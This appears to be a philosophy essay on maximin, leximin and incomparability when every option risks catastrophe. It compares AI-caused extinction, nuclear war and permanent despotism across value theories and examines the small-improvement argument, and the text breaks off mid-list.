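# Near-ties, vagueness and incomparability among catastrophic worst cases

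## Worst-case rules and the comparisons they need

A worst-case rule ranks options by the worst outcome each could lead to. Economists and philosophers have developed several such rules for decisions in which nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. The best known is maximin, which picks the option whose worst case is least bad. Leximin breaks ties between equally bad worst cases by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. Some writers use maximin to formalize the precautionary principle, the idea in environmental and health policy that governments should act against a serious threat before science has proved that the threat is real.

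Worst-case rules are easiest to apply when only one option is safe. They are harder to apply when every option could end in catastrophe, because we must then compare the catastrophes with each other. The choice may depend on whether two terrible outcomes are exactly equal, slightly unequal, or impossible to rank.

### Options, states and outcomes

The standard description of a decision starts from a list of states, which are ways the world might turn out that the decision-maker does not control. An option yields one outcome in each state, so *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) treats an option as a function from states to outcomes. A decision problem then fits in a table with a row for each option and a column for each state.

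The table contains no probabilities, and authors use different terms for that situation. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, calls it complete ignorance, while Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, call it "complete uncertainty". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reserves "ignorance" for a worse situation, in which the list of possible outcomes is also incomplete. Worst-case rules need that list, because an outcome nobody has thought of cannot count as any option's worst case. The ignorance that matters here is therefore Maskin's kind, with known outcomes and unknown probabilities.

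### Maximin and leximin

Maximin works in two steps. First find the worst outcome in each option's row. Then compare those worst outcomes and choose the option whose worst is best. If xᵢ stands for the value of option x in state i, then x is strictly better than y exactly when

min(x₁, …, xₙ) > min(y₁, …, yₙ).

Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. It therefore treats two options with outcomes (−100, 0) and (−100, 50) as equally good, even though the second is never worse than the first and is much better in one state.

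Leximin avoids that problem. It lists each option's outcomes from worst to best, whatever states they come from, and compares the first entries. If one is better, that option wins. If they are exactly equal, it compares the second entries, and so on. Some authors build this tie-break into maximin itself. *Minimizing Maximin*, for instance, adds to the rule the step-by-step procedure that the political philosopher John Rawls recommended for his principle of justice.

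Leximin counts repeated outcomes separately, which matters in an example from Blume and colleagues. Let x be (30, 60, 10, 50) and y be (30, 10, 70, 10). Both have a worst outcome of 10, so maximin is indifferent. A rival tie-break, the protective criterion, sets aside the states in which the two options do equally well and compares the minimums over the rest. Those are also both 10, so the tie remains. Leximin compares the second-worst outcomes next and ranks x higher. The second-worst outcome is 30 for x but 10 for y, because y yields 10 in two states.

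Because leximin counts states, its ranking can depend on how finely they are described. Suppose two options yield (0, 3) and (2, 0). Leximin prefers the first, because after the tie at 0 it compares 3 with 2. If we split the first state into two states with the same outcomes as before, the options become (0, 0, 3) and (2, 2, 0). The second-worst outcomes are now 0 and 2, so leximin prefers the second option. Maximin is indifferent under both descriptions. Leximin therefore violates the requirement that splitting a state should not change the choice, which Maskin thinks captures the idea of complete ignorance better than any other requirement.

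He also proves, in leximin's favour, that it is the only rule that meets the following conditions when outcomes come in infinitely many levels of value. The rule must choose consistently as options are added or removed, and never pick an option if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. Its choices must depend on the order of outcomes alone, and not on the names of states or on states in which the options do not differ. Finally, it must not always choose as if the best will happen.

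### Build quickly, build slowly or pause

A hypothetical government must decide whether its developers build advanced AI quickly, build it slowly, or pause. Stewart mentions slowing AI research as one of the choices people face under severe uncertainty. The numbers below are invented and are not estimates of real risks. Higher numbers are better. In state 1, every option ends in catastrophe. A pause might fail, for example, because less careful developers elsewhere carry on.

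| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build quickly | −100 | −20 | 90 |
| Build slowly | −98 | −30 | 50 |
| Pause | −96 | −40 | 10 |

The worst cases are −100, −98 and −96, so maximin chooses the pause. Leximin chooses it too, because it compares second-worst outcomes only when the worst cases tie. The pause beats building slowly by 2 points and building quickly by 4. In the other two states the order is reversed, and the pause falls short of building quickly by 20 points in state 2 and by 80 in state 3.

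An exact tie would change leximin's result. If all three worst cases were −98, maximin would allow any of the options, while leximin would choose building quickly because its second-worst outcome is −20, compared with −30 and −40 for the others. A tie between two options can also be enough. If only the worst case of building quickly improved, to −96.01, leximin would still choose the pause. A further improvement of 0.01, to −96, would tie building quickly with the pause and rule out building slowly. Leximin would then choose building quickly for its better second-worst outcome.

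Rules that weigh the size of differences give the opposite result on the original figures. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best available outcome in each state, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfalls are 4 for building quickly, 40 for building slowly and 80 for the pause, so this rule favours building quickly. Expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, would favour the pause only if state 1 had a probability above five-sixths.

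The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection with a smaller table, in which maximin prefers (7, 6) to (15, 5). The rule gives up a much better best case for a worst case only one point higher. The entry argues that this looks excessively cautious if the sizes of the numbers are meaningful and no important threshold lies between 5 and 6.

### Why the worst case might decide

Few defenders recommend maximin for every decision. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on Rawls, confines it to cases that meet four conditions: the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable; the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees; the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and the threats are realistic. He gives buying insurance as an everyday example.

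As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, these conditions make sense together only if the guaranteed minimum is acceptable. In the table above it is not, because the pause guarantees only that the outcome will be no worse than −96, which is a catastrophe. Gardiner's argument therefore does not cover a choice in which every option could end in catastrophe, and anyone who applies maximin there needs another reason to do so.

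Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two possible foundations for these arguments. The first is ambiguity-aversion, on which people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The second, which she thinks is better, is risk-avoidance, on which people may give worse scenarios extra weight even when they know the probabilities. Neither depends on a safe option. But Buchak also shows how to adapt both so that worst cases get more weight without getting all of it. On a mild enough version, the 80 points in state 3 could outweigh the 4 in state 1, so an argument for caution does not by itself establish maximin.

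*Maximin*, an article on regulation, is even more cautious about the rule. It argues that the rule is a bad idea in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, and is attractive only under certain conditions, including that officials cannot assign probabilities at all. Even then, the article argues, the rule poses a difficulty when removing a danger means giving up very large gains.

In *The Limits of Precaution*, Hansson (1997) applies maximin to a case where either choice could end in disaster. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about why. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm land animals that drink the water. On one scientific opinion, the lake will die whatever anyone does. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst case is −17 with the iron acetate and −12 without it. Maximin therefore recommends doing nothing, even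 though on another opinion the iron acetate would save the lake. Both worst cases include the death of the lake, so the lesser harm to animals decides between them. Hansson accepts doing nothing as the precautionary choice.

### What the rules presuppose

Both rules need only the order of the values. Ranking the nine values in the building-and-pausing table from 1 for the worst to 9 for the best gives (1, 6, 9) for building quickly, (2, 5, 8) for building slowly and (3, 4, 7) for the pause, and both rules still choose the pause. Maskin thinks it odd to base a theory that rejects probabilities on utilities that economists derive from assumptions about gambles, and his result about leximin needs only an order of outcomes. But an order alone does not define "slightly worse". Anyone who wants to call −96 and −98 nearly the same, or to have a rule treat them as a tie, also needs some measure of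 distance between outcomes.

The order must be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good. Writing outcomes as numbers implicitly assumes this, since of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal. For example, Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, takes every outcome to be a number between 0 and 1, so any two outcomes can be ranked.

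Maximin relies on completeness both to identify each option's worst outcome and to compare those outcomes across options. Suppose that a pause could lead in one state of the world to a war that kills hundreds of millions and in another to a permanent tyranny, and that neither is worse and they are not equally bad. Then the pause has no single worst case, and the first step fails. If each option does have a clear worst outcome but those outcomes cannot be compared with one another, the second step fails. Hansson concludes that precaution in general is possible only where outcomes are comparable in value, so that people can determine which is worst.

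A particular decision may not require a complete order, however. Maximin can be applied without knowing whether 90 is better than 50. If the pause's worst case is better than those of both building options, it also doesn't matter how those two compare with each other. Missing comparisons cause problems only when they are among the contenders for the best worst case.

The other requirement is transitivity, which means that if A equals or beats B in value, and B equals or beats C, then A must also equal or beat C. Without it, the three worst cases could form a cycle, each better than the next and the last better than the first, and no option would have the best worst case. Transitivity also applies to ties, so if building quickly ties with building slowly, and building slowly ties with the pause, then building quickly must tie with the pause.

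According to Stewart, choosing the best options by a complete and transitive ranking guarantees contraction consistency, which means that an option choosable from a larger set stays choosable when other options are removed. It also guarantees that if two options are both choosable from a small set, adding more options cannot leave only one of them choosable.

Leximin ranks two options by their worst cases and compares their second-worst outcomes only if the worst cases are exactly equally good. If the worst cases are not equally good but neither is better, leximin doesn't specify what to do. A decision-maker who then compares the second-worst outcomes is adding a new rule.

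### Five ways two worst cases can compare

One worst case may be better than the other, even if the difference seems too small to decide anything, as in a near-tie. The two may be exactly equal, in which case any improvement to one makes it better than the other. They may be on a par, which the philosopher Ruth Chang has proposed as a fourth relation between comparable outcomes when neither is better and they are not equally good. They may be incomparable, meaning that no positive comparative relation holds between them. Or their ranking may be vague, a borderline case in which it is indeterminate or unknowable which is better.

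"Unranked" is a neutral word for the last three. Many philosophers write "incommensurable" instead, but that word has more than one meaning. Sometimes it means only that two things share no unit of measurement, which is not a problem for maximin, because maximin needs only an order. Maximin does have a problem with items that are incommensurable in the broader sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, where neither item is better and they are not equally good.

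Not knowing what would happen is a different problem, and maximin handles it in a definite way. We divide the states until each option has one outcome in each, then judge each option by its worst outcome. Suppose nobody can tell whether the pause in state 1 would lead to −96 or to −104. State 1 then becomes two states, one for each possibility. If the figures for the building options are the same in both, the pause's worst case is −104 and building slowly is the maximin choice.

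An unranked pair is different because the difficulty can remain even with full information. If we had a complete account of the war and the tyranny, including every death, every year of oppression and every later consequence, we might be able to tell which is worse. In that case, the problem was ignorance of the facts. If we still could not tell, the pair may be unranked, and splitting the states further would not help. Stewart allows for this possibility when he observes that people may lack determinate values, and not just the ability to discover their values by introspection. Some philosophers think that a vague ranking has a hidden correct answer, but even on their view, more facts about casualties or duration would not reveal which outcome is worse.

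## When two catastrophes are equally bad

Leximin moves on to second-worst outcomes only after an exact tie, so anyone who uses it needs to know when two catastrophes tie. That depends on what makes a catastrophe bad, which philosophers dispute. Four pairs of outcomes bring out the dispute:

- extinction through AI, and extinction through war in the same year;
- extinction in 2035, and extinction in 2060;
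- extinction, and a global despotism that lasts as long as humanity would have lasted;
- two lasting despotisms that differ slightly.

Assume that we know all the facts about each outcome, so that only questions of value remain.

### Views of what makes extinction bad

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. On a person-affecting view, it depends on how the outcome affects particular people, and the simplest version counts only people who already exist. Suffering-focused views put reducing suffering ahead of increasing happiness, and a strict version counts only suffering.

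Philosophers also disagree about whether extinction is bad over and above the deaths it involves. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only insofar as dying out brings suffering or premature death. On a further-loss view, the absence of later generations is bad as well. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* recounts the best-known example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which one war kills 99 percent of humanity and another kills everyone. Parfit thought the second war was many times worse. On an equivalence view, with a population of 8 billion, it is worse only by 80 million more deaths and whatever suffering goes with them.

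Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them. Some philosophers think this matters because so many flourishing lives could follow. Others think humanity is itself valuable and that we should conserve it. The total view is one further-loss view, while the simplest person-affecting view is an equivalence view. The last row of the table is for further-loss views that value several things, such as humanity's survival, its freedom, and its art and science.

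| View | AI or war, same year | 2035 or 2060 | Extinction or despotism | Two similar despotisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Tie if total welfare is equal | 2060 better, but a near-tie as a share of the loss | Clear ranking, unless lives under despotism average exactly zero | Milder one better |
| Person-affecting (existing people only) | Tie if the same people lose the same amount | 2060 clearly better | Despotism better if existing people's lives stay worth living | Milder one better, possibly a near-tie |
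| Suffering-focused (strict) | Tie if suffering is equal | 2035 better | Extinction better | The one with less suffering better |
| Equivalence | Tie if the dying is equally bad | The extinctions may tie even if the outcomes do not | No ranking without a view of how bad despotism is | Does not apply |
| Further-loss (several values) | Tie if the same things are lost | 2060 better if the extra years add something of value | Possibly no ranking | Milder one better, unless the values conflict |

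### Extinction through AI or through war

Suppose that an AI system kills everyone in 2035 in one outcome, a nuclear war does so in the other, and nothing of value survives in either. If the same people die with the same amount of suffering, the outcomes tie exactly on every view in the table. But the tie is easily broken. If the AI kills instantly while the war starves people over a year, the war adds as much as 8 billion person-years of suffering, which makes it worse on any view that counts suffering.

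The cause of a catastrophe could matter even if the suffering were the same. *Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova, 2026) lists five features of the process of extinction that might make it better or worse: how much suffering there is, whether people consent, whether anyone intends the extinction, whether those who decide have legitimate authority, and whether the extinction is reversible. The paper's entries for a misaligned AI and for a war among democracies differ only on legitimacy, which is "absent" for the AI and "mixed" for the war, because voters elected the governments. Someone who gives legitimacy any weight could therefore rank the war as slightly less bad.

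Legitimacy is a weak tie-breaker. Akova notes that governments may forfeit their legitimacy on the way to extinction, and that people who elected a government may not have consented to its war policy. Legitimacy also seems to affect how wrong a decision was more than how bad its result is. A worst-case rule ranks results, so legitimacy can break the tie only for someone who thinks an illegitimate origin makes an outcome worse. Akova's labels are also coarse, so two extinctions with "high" suffering could differ by millions of agonizing deaths, which would probably matter more than whether the governments were elected.

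What survives a catastrophe could make a much larger difference to how bad it is. Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the replacement of humans by other intelligent, sentient beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Even a takeover by AI that feels nothing might not be one, if the AI went on to create many beings with good lives.

Suppose that AI drives humanity extinct, that humanity would otherwise have had a future of 10¹⁶ good lives, and that AI successors achieve one millionth of that future's value. That is worth 10 billion good lives, more than the number of people now alive. On the total view, this extinction would be far less bad than extinction through a war that left no successors. If the successors' lives were instead as bad as 10 billion good lives are good, extinction through AI would be far worse than extinction through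 the war. On the simplest person-affecting view, the successors make no difference, because they do not benefit the people who died.

Further-loss views divide on this point. An AI civilization might continue human science and art, but whether it would preserve humanity depends on what "humanity" means. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word in many ways, without clear agreement on its meaning. Greaves uses it as shorthand for intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. That would include a sentient AI, though someone who wants to conserve *Homo sapiens* would not count it.

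The survival of other animals can also break the tie. If a war spares animals that an AI would have destroyed, the war is less bad on the total view, provided the animals' lives are good on balance. On a strict suffering-focused view, any suffering those animals experience counts against the war.

### Extinction in 2035 or in 2060

If extinction comes in 2060 instead of 2035, a population of 8 billion has 25 more years:

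8 × 10⁹ people × 25 years = 2 × 10¹¹ person-years.

That is 200 billion person-years. Now compare it with the future that extinction destroys, again assuming 10¹⁶ lives, each of 80 years:

10¹⁶ lives × 80 years = 8 × 10¹⁷ person-years.

The first figure is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the second, or 2.5 parts in 10 million. On the total view, the later extinction is better if the extra years are good on balance. The improvement is a negligible share of what is lost but enormous in absolute terms, since 200 billion person-years equals 2.5 billion lives of 80 years each.

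The difference between two catastrophes can be a tiny fraction of the future and still amount to billions of person-years, so "nearly equal" has no definite meaning until we choose a measure. A rule that treats worst cases within some tolerance ε of each other as tied has to state ε in some unit. A tolerance of one part in a million of the future would cover differences of up to 800 billion person-years.

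The share also depends on how long a future we assume. Thorstad's simple model gives every century the same value v and the same risk r of extinction, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20 percent a century, the future is worth four centuries, and 25 years is one-sixteenth of it. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the future is worth 999 centuries, and 25 years is about one part in 4,000. So people who think humanity is in great danger have less reason to treat the two dates as nearly equal. Worst-case rules don't use probabilities, so anyone who applies one can't measure the share against Thorstad's expected value and has to stipulate another yardstick.

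If only existing people count, extinction in 2035 is much worse than extinction in 2060. Someone who will be 30 in 2035 and would otherwise live to 80 would lose 50 years of life to the earlier extinction and 25 to the later one.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how much such years can matter. He asks when to develop superintelligence, considering only the interests of existing people, and compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His models suggest that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. According to Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead*, launching immediately is sometimes the best choice in these models even when the probability of doom is 95 percent. Haggstrom finds the focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the vast number of people who might live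 in the far future.

A strict suffering-focused view reverses the ranking. Twenty-five more years of human life contain 25 more years of illness, grief and pain, so if the dying is equally bad in both outcomes, extinction in 2035 is better. Greaves notes that views that very strongly prioritize reducing suffering are less likely to imply that premature extinction is bad at all.

On an equivalence view, an extinction in 2035 and one in 2060 are equally bad as events if equally many people die, at the same ages and in the same way. But maximin and leximin compare whole outcomes, and the outcome with the later extinction includes 25 more years of human history. An equivalence theorist still needs some view about the value of those years.

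### Extinction or a lasting despotism

Suppose the despotism rules over the same 10¹⁶ future lives, and let w be their average value as a fraction of a good life. If we ignore the people alive at the start, the total view puts the despotism w × 10¹⁶ good lives above extinction, so the two tie only if w is exactly zero. If w is 0.01, the despotism is better by the equivalent of 100 trillion good lives, and if w is −0.01, it is worse by the same amount.

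The total view therefore almost guarantees a clear ranking, but a slight change in how good or bad an average life is can reverse it. People who know everything about daily life under the regime may still disagree about whether such a life is worth living. If there is no precise point at which a life stops being worth living, the ranking itself may be vague.

If only existing people count, the despotism is better than extinction as long as their lives remain worth living. But many defenders of person-affecting views also want to count future misery, and hold that it is bad to create a miserable life but not good to create a happy one. On a strict version of this view, happy lives cannot make up for miserable ones. If 1 percent of the 10¹⁶ lives are miserable (100 trillion lives), extinction is then better however happy everyone else is.

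On other versions of the person-affecting approach, adding a person with a decent life makes the outcome neither better nor worse, nor exactly equally good. Extinction and a mild despotism could then be unranked. Greaves says only that it is less clear what a person-affecting approach implies about the badness of extinction, and the differences between versions explain why.

On the strict suffering-focused view, extinction is better than the despotism unless dying out involves more suffering than the despotism's whole history. An equivalence view does not settle which is worse, because it implies that missing generations do not count against extinction but does not specify how bad the despotism is.

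Further-loss views that include several values are the most likely to leave pairs of catastrophes unranked. Extinction ends human art and science, while under despotism humanity survives but loses its freedom. Someone who values both survival and freedom, but has no rate for trading one against the other, may be unable to rank the two outcomes even if they know all the facts.

### Two slightly different despotisms

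The second despotism might allow everyone one more free hour a week and otherwise be the same. If that makes each life better by only one-thousandth of a good life, the total gain over 10¹⁶ lives equals 10 trillion good lives, so the milder regime is clearly better on the total view.

The person-affecting view is less straightforward. As Greaves mentions in a different context, even trivial actions can change which people later exist. A free hour a week would change when people meet and have children, so within a few generations the two regimes would probably rule over different people. Nobody in those later generations would be better off under the milder regime, because they would not have existed under the harsher one. If we count only people alive when the regime begins, the case for the milder one rests on what they gain in their lifetimes.

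The two regimes become harder to rank if one has less surveillance but the other has less hunger. The small-improvement test can show whether they are equally bad. If they are, a slight improvement to either one would make it the better of the two.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Writers on these risks often class both extinction and permanent despotism as existential catastrophes. Greaves's analysis of the possible definitions of that term shows why this does not imply that the two are equally bad.

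She starts by defining the catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults with this definition. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction is catastrophic only when it is premature. Our descendants might also evolve into another species without any loss, so the species itself is not what matters. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

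That definition is still too narrow for Greaves's purpose, because it leaves out a nuclear war from which civilization never recovers, a permanent totalitarian regime, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. She therefore defines an existential catastrophe as an event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. For simplicity, she assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and says that people who reject this will need a different benchmark.

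On the definition she prefers, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently wipes out a large share of the value that humanity's future can be expected to have. Let V be the expected value of the future as things stand, V_C its expected value if event C were to happen, and V_X its expected value if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. Leaving permanence aside, C is an existential catastrophe when

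V − V_C > α(V − V_X),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that α might be 90 percent but says that 50 percent would also be reasonable. She thinks it desirable for the definition to be vague here, because the concept is.

Greaves uses the phrase "if C were to happen" to ask what an event would bring about, not what we could infer from it. This avoids confusing a catastrophe with evidence of one. In one of her examples, a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and humanity later finds out. The regime was already permanent, so discovering this is terrible news but does not cause the catastrophe.

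Other writers define existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential. Greaves objects that if "potential" means the best future still possible, this definition excludes a dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of being overthrown, because a good future remains possible even though most of the expected value is gone. Under maximin, only the state in which the regime survives would count. Of her definitions, the most useful for worst-case rules is one she considers but does not finally adopt. It measures the value actually lost, so it needs no probabilities.

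Under any of these definitions that use a threshold, existential catastrophes can be very unequal. Suppose α is 90 percent, and one catastrophe leaves 9 percent of the future's value while another leaves none. Both qualify, but if the future would have held 10¹⁶ good lives, they differ by the equivalent of 900 trillion good lives. These definitions also set no limit on how bad a catastrophe can be, so a future of endless misery qualifies along with painless extinction.

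### Do futures fall into two clusters?

Existential catastrophes might still in fact be near-ties, if the ones that could really happen are all about equally bad. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) examine a claim of this kind, which they call Dichotomy. It holds that possible futures fall into two clusters, one of low or near-zero value and one of very high value, with little probability in between. It also holds that nothing we do can move the future outside these clusters.

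Dichotomy could support Maxipok, Bostrom's principle that people pursuing the impartial good should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The argument also assumes that differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters. Together, these claims would make existential catastrophes near-ties relative to that gap.

MacAskill and Assadi reject Dichotomy, which might be true if every surviving civilization eventually converged on a near-best society. They argue that this convergence could fail because an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid hearing the arguments. The resulting society could have any value from the best possible to the worst.

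Dichotomy might also follow if goodness has a low upper limit that most surviving civilizations would nearly reach. But badness does not seem to have a matching lower limit. Imagine a future in which the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. MacAskill and Assadi find it at least fairly plausible that a hell ten times as large would be ten times as bad. If so, bad futures vary immensely in how bad they are.

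The best use of resources may also be vastly better than almost any other, which would make every other future nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as the next, but perceived light, sound and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests a narrower range. Even if the best use were a thousand times better than the rest, different groups might divide up the resources of space. The value of the future could then be anywhere between nothing and the maximum, depending on how much the best-motivated groups controlled. Uncertainty about all of this tends to make the clusters even less distinct.

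Suppose a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero but make all future civilization 5 percent less valuable. If the future is worth 100 and extinction zero, expected value falls from 99 to 95. Maxipok still recommends the government, because the rule treats all futures that avoid catastrophe as equally good.

The best reply to these objections is to weaken Dichotomy. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, one commenter suggests that most lasting changes away from the best futures would leave worlds less than 10 percent as good as they could have been. This version allows exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a good civilization and a worthless one. It is more plausible than the strict version, and it may be enough to support Maxipok as a rule of thumb. Another commenter argues that division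 among vast numbers of groups would support Dichotomy, because the differences between territories would average out.

The weaker claim makes many catastrophes near-ties as a share of the best future, but not in absolute terms, since a tenth of 10¹⁶ lives is a quadrillion lives. Defending it also requires an answer to the possibility of futures much worse than extinction. The second commenter doubts that such futures are likely, because people whose lives were not worth living could end them, but makes an exception for suffering inflicted to threaten altruists. A despotism that prevented its subjects from dying could be another exception.

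Such futures still matter under a worst-case rule such as maximin, even if they are improbable, because the rule ignores probability. Dichotomy is a claim about where most of the probability lies, so it does not rule them out. If an option could lead to a vast and lasting hell in even one of the states under consideration, that hell is its worst case, and it may be much worse than extinction.

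## The small-improvement argument applied to catastrophes

Someone who values both survival and freedom may find that neither extinction nor a lasting despotism seems worse than the other. If that meant the two were equally bad, leximin would go on to compare second-worst outcomes. The small-improvement argument gives a reason to doubt that they are equally bad. If they were, a slight improvement to one should make it the better of the two, but with outcomes as different as extinction and despotism, a slight improvement often seems not to be enough.

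### From careers to catastrophes

Versions of the argument go back to the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce gave a fuller version in a 1958 paper, attributing it to Howard Raiffa. Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* quotes Ronald de Sousa's 1974 example of a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so if she were truly indifferent, she would also prefer $1,500 to her virtue. She does not, and de Sousa concluded that the alternatives are incomparable. In 1986 Joseph Raz made a similar point about value, using a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist.

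*The possibility of parity* (Chang 2002) gave the argument its name. Chang compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that neither seems better as a career. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career but does not seem to make it better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been equally good to begin with, the extra money would have made the legal career better.

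The same reasoning applies to catastrophes. Let E be extinction, and let D be a global despotism that lasts as long as humanity would have lasted. D+ is the same despotism with slightly better rations for everyone.

1. D+ is better than D.
2. Neither E nor D is better than the other.
3. D+ is not better than E.
4. If E and D were equally good, then D+, which is better than D, would also be better than E.
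5. So E and D are not equally good (from 1, 3 and 4).
6. So E and D are unranked (from 2 and 5).

"Better" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument, and here it means better overall. The conclusion would not follow if D+ were better than D only in how well it feeds people, while E and D were compared on everything that matters.

The premises also imply that E and D+ are unranked. If E were better than D+, or exactly as good, it would be better than D, which premise 2 rules out. So E is unranked against both D and D+, even though D+ is better than D.

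### Where transitivity comes in

Premise 4 relies on transitivity across equality. In symbols:

if D+ > D and D = E, then D+ > E.

van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, prove that when three outcomes fit the first three premises, the argument is valid exactly when this principle holds among them.

Some versions of the argument seem to avoid assuming transitivity across equality. One by Chang instead lets us substitute equally good items for each other in any comparison. If E and D are equal, we can replace D with E in "D+ is better than D" to get "D+ is better than E", which contradicts premise 3. Messerli and Reuter claim that ordinary logic is enough for this step. But as Raleigh points out, logic allows substitution only when two names stand for the same thing. Extinction and despotism are different outcomes even if they are equally bad, so the substitution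 needs a further principle about value, and that principle implies transitivity across equality.

Raleigh's main objection is that the argument can also be used against transitivity. If we assume completeness, and neither E nor D is better, they must be equal. But D+ is better than D and not better than E, so transitivity across equality fails. The first three premises therefore show only that completeness and transitivity cannot both be true, which gives us no reason to reject completeness in particular.

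We need other grounds for choosing between transitivity and completeness. A traditional argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can become "money pumps", paying for a series of trades that leaves them worse off than when they started. Raleigh replies that money-pump arguments rely on completeness, so they do not show which principle to keep. Defenders of completeness include Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl, who argue from how comparative words work in ordinary language. Messerli and Reuter's experiments suggest that most people would violate transitivity in hard cases, but this does not settle the matter, because people may be reasoning badly. Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice.

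We have another reason to keep transitivity here. Without it, we could say that E equals both D and D+, even though D+ is better than D. Van Hees and colleagues note that such a ranking is complete and has no cycles of "better than". But E and D would then be equal in a weaker sense than an exact tie requires, because improving D to D+ would not make it better than E. Leximin's tie-break presupposes an exact tie, which E and D would still lack.

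Van Hees and colleagues show that the first three premises, together with a condition weaker than full transitivity called Suzumura consistency, imply that at least one pair of outcomes is unranked. Suzumura consistency forbids a chain in which each outcome is at least as good as the next but the last is better than the first. The result does not identify which pair is unranked. For example, E and D might be equally good while E and D+ are unranked.

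### Is neither better, or do we just not know?

Premise 1 is the easiest to defend. Better rations are an improvement if everything else stays the same, including how long the regime lasts. Someone who counts only benefits to particular people can also accept the premise, because better rations benefit the people alive when the regime begins.

Premise 2 is harder to defend, because on both the total view and the strict suffering-focused view, one of extinction and despotism is almost always worse than the other. The premise is most plausible for someone who values both survival and freedom and has no rate for trading one against the other.

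Even then, "neither is better" is a stronger claim than "I can't tell which is better". According to Raleigh, the legal philosopher Donald Regan argued that a fully rational person would never be justified in accepting the first three premises together, and should conclude only that they are uncertain how the options compare.

An uncertain person can hesitate in the way the argument describes. Suppose someone accepts the total view but does not know how good life under the despotism would be. They think its average value lies between −0.01 and 0.01 of a good life, with every value in that range equally likely. They therefore think there is a 50 percent chance that D is better than E.

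Now suppose the extra rations improve each life by one-thousandth of a good life. Over 10¹⁶ lives, that adds the equivalent of 10 trillion good lives, but it raises the chance that the despotism is better than extinction only to 55 percent. This person is sure that D+ is better than D but unsure whether either is better than E. Yet on the total view, all three outcomes have a definite ranking.

In that example, the average quality of life under the regime would settle the question. Someone who values both survival and freedom may already know all such facts and still hesitate. Regan could reply that this person is uncertain about value itself, because there is a correct rate for trading survival against freedom and they have not found it. If so, one outcome may be better. Long reflection that finds no such rate is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because the question is difficult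 and few people have much practice comparing the end of humanity with its permanent subjection. Feeling torn is therefore not enough to establish premise 2, which depends on a substantive view about value.

### Is the improvement just too small?

The worry about Premise 3 is instead that D+ may be better than E, and that we miss this because a slightly larger ration seems trivial next to the end of humanity.

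Suppose extinction through AI and extinction through war would be exactly equally bad. Now suppose that one of the war's 8 billion victims dies painlessly instead of in agony. On any view that counts suffering, this makes the war slightly better than it was, and therefore slightly better than extinction through AI.

The extra rations are a vastly larger improvement, benefiting 10¹⁶ people and adding up to 10 trillion good lives. If one less painful death can break a tie, it is hard to see how the rations could be too small to break one. So if D+ is not better than E, the better explanation is that E and D were not tied, rather than that the improvement was too small.

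The objector can answer that our judgement is less precise when the outcomes are very different. Kitchen scales that measure to the nearest ten grams will not register a gram of flour, but the flour still has weight. Similarly, we can easily see that one less painful death matters when two extinctions are otherwise alike, but we may fail to see that better rations make a despotism preferable to extinction. This is a serious reply because it explains why the same person would notice a tiny improvement in one case and miss a huge one in the other. If it is right, we may only be uncertain about which outcome is worse.

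Van Hees and colleagues show that the argument also works with small deteriorations. Let D− be the despotism D with slightly worse rations. If E and D were equally good, E would be better than D−. If E does not seem better than D−, that is another reason to deny that E and D are equally good.

Combining the two tests lets us do without premise 2 as a separate assumption. Suppose that D+ is not better than E, and that E is not better than D−. Then:

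- D is not better than E, because D+ would then be better than E as well.
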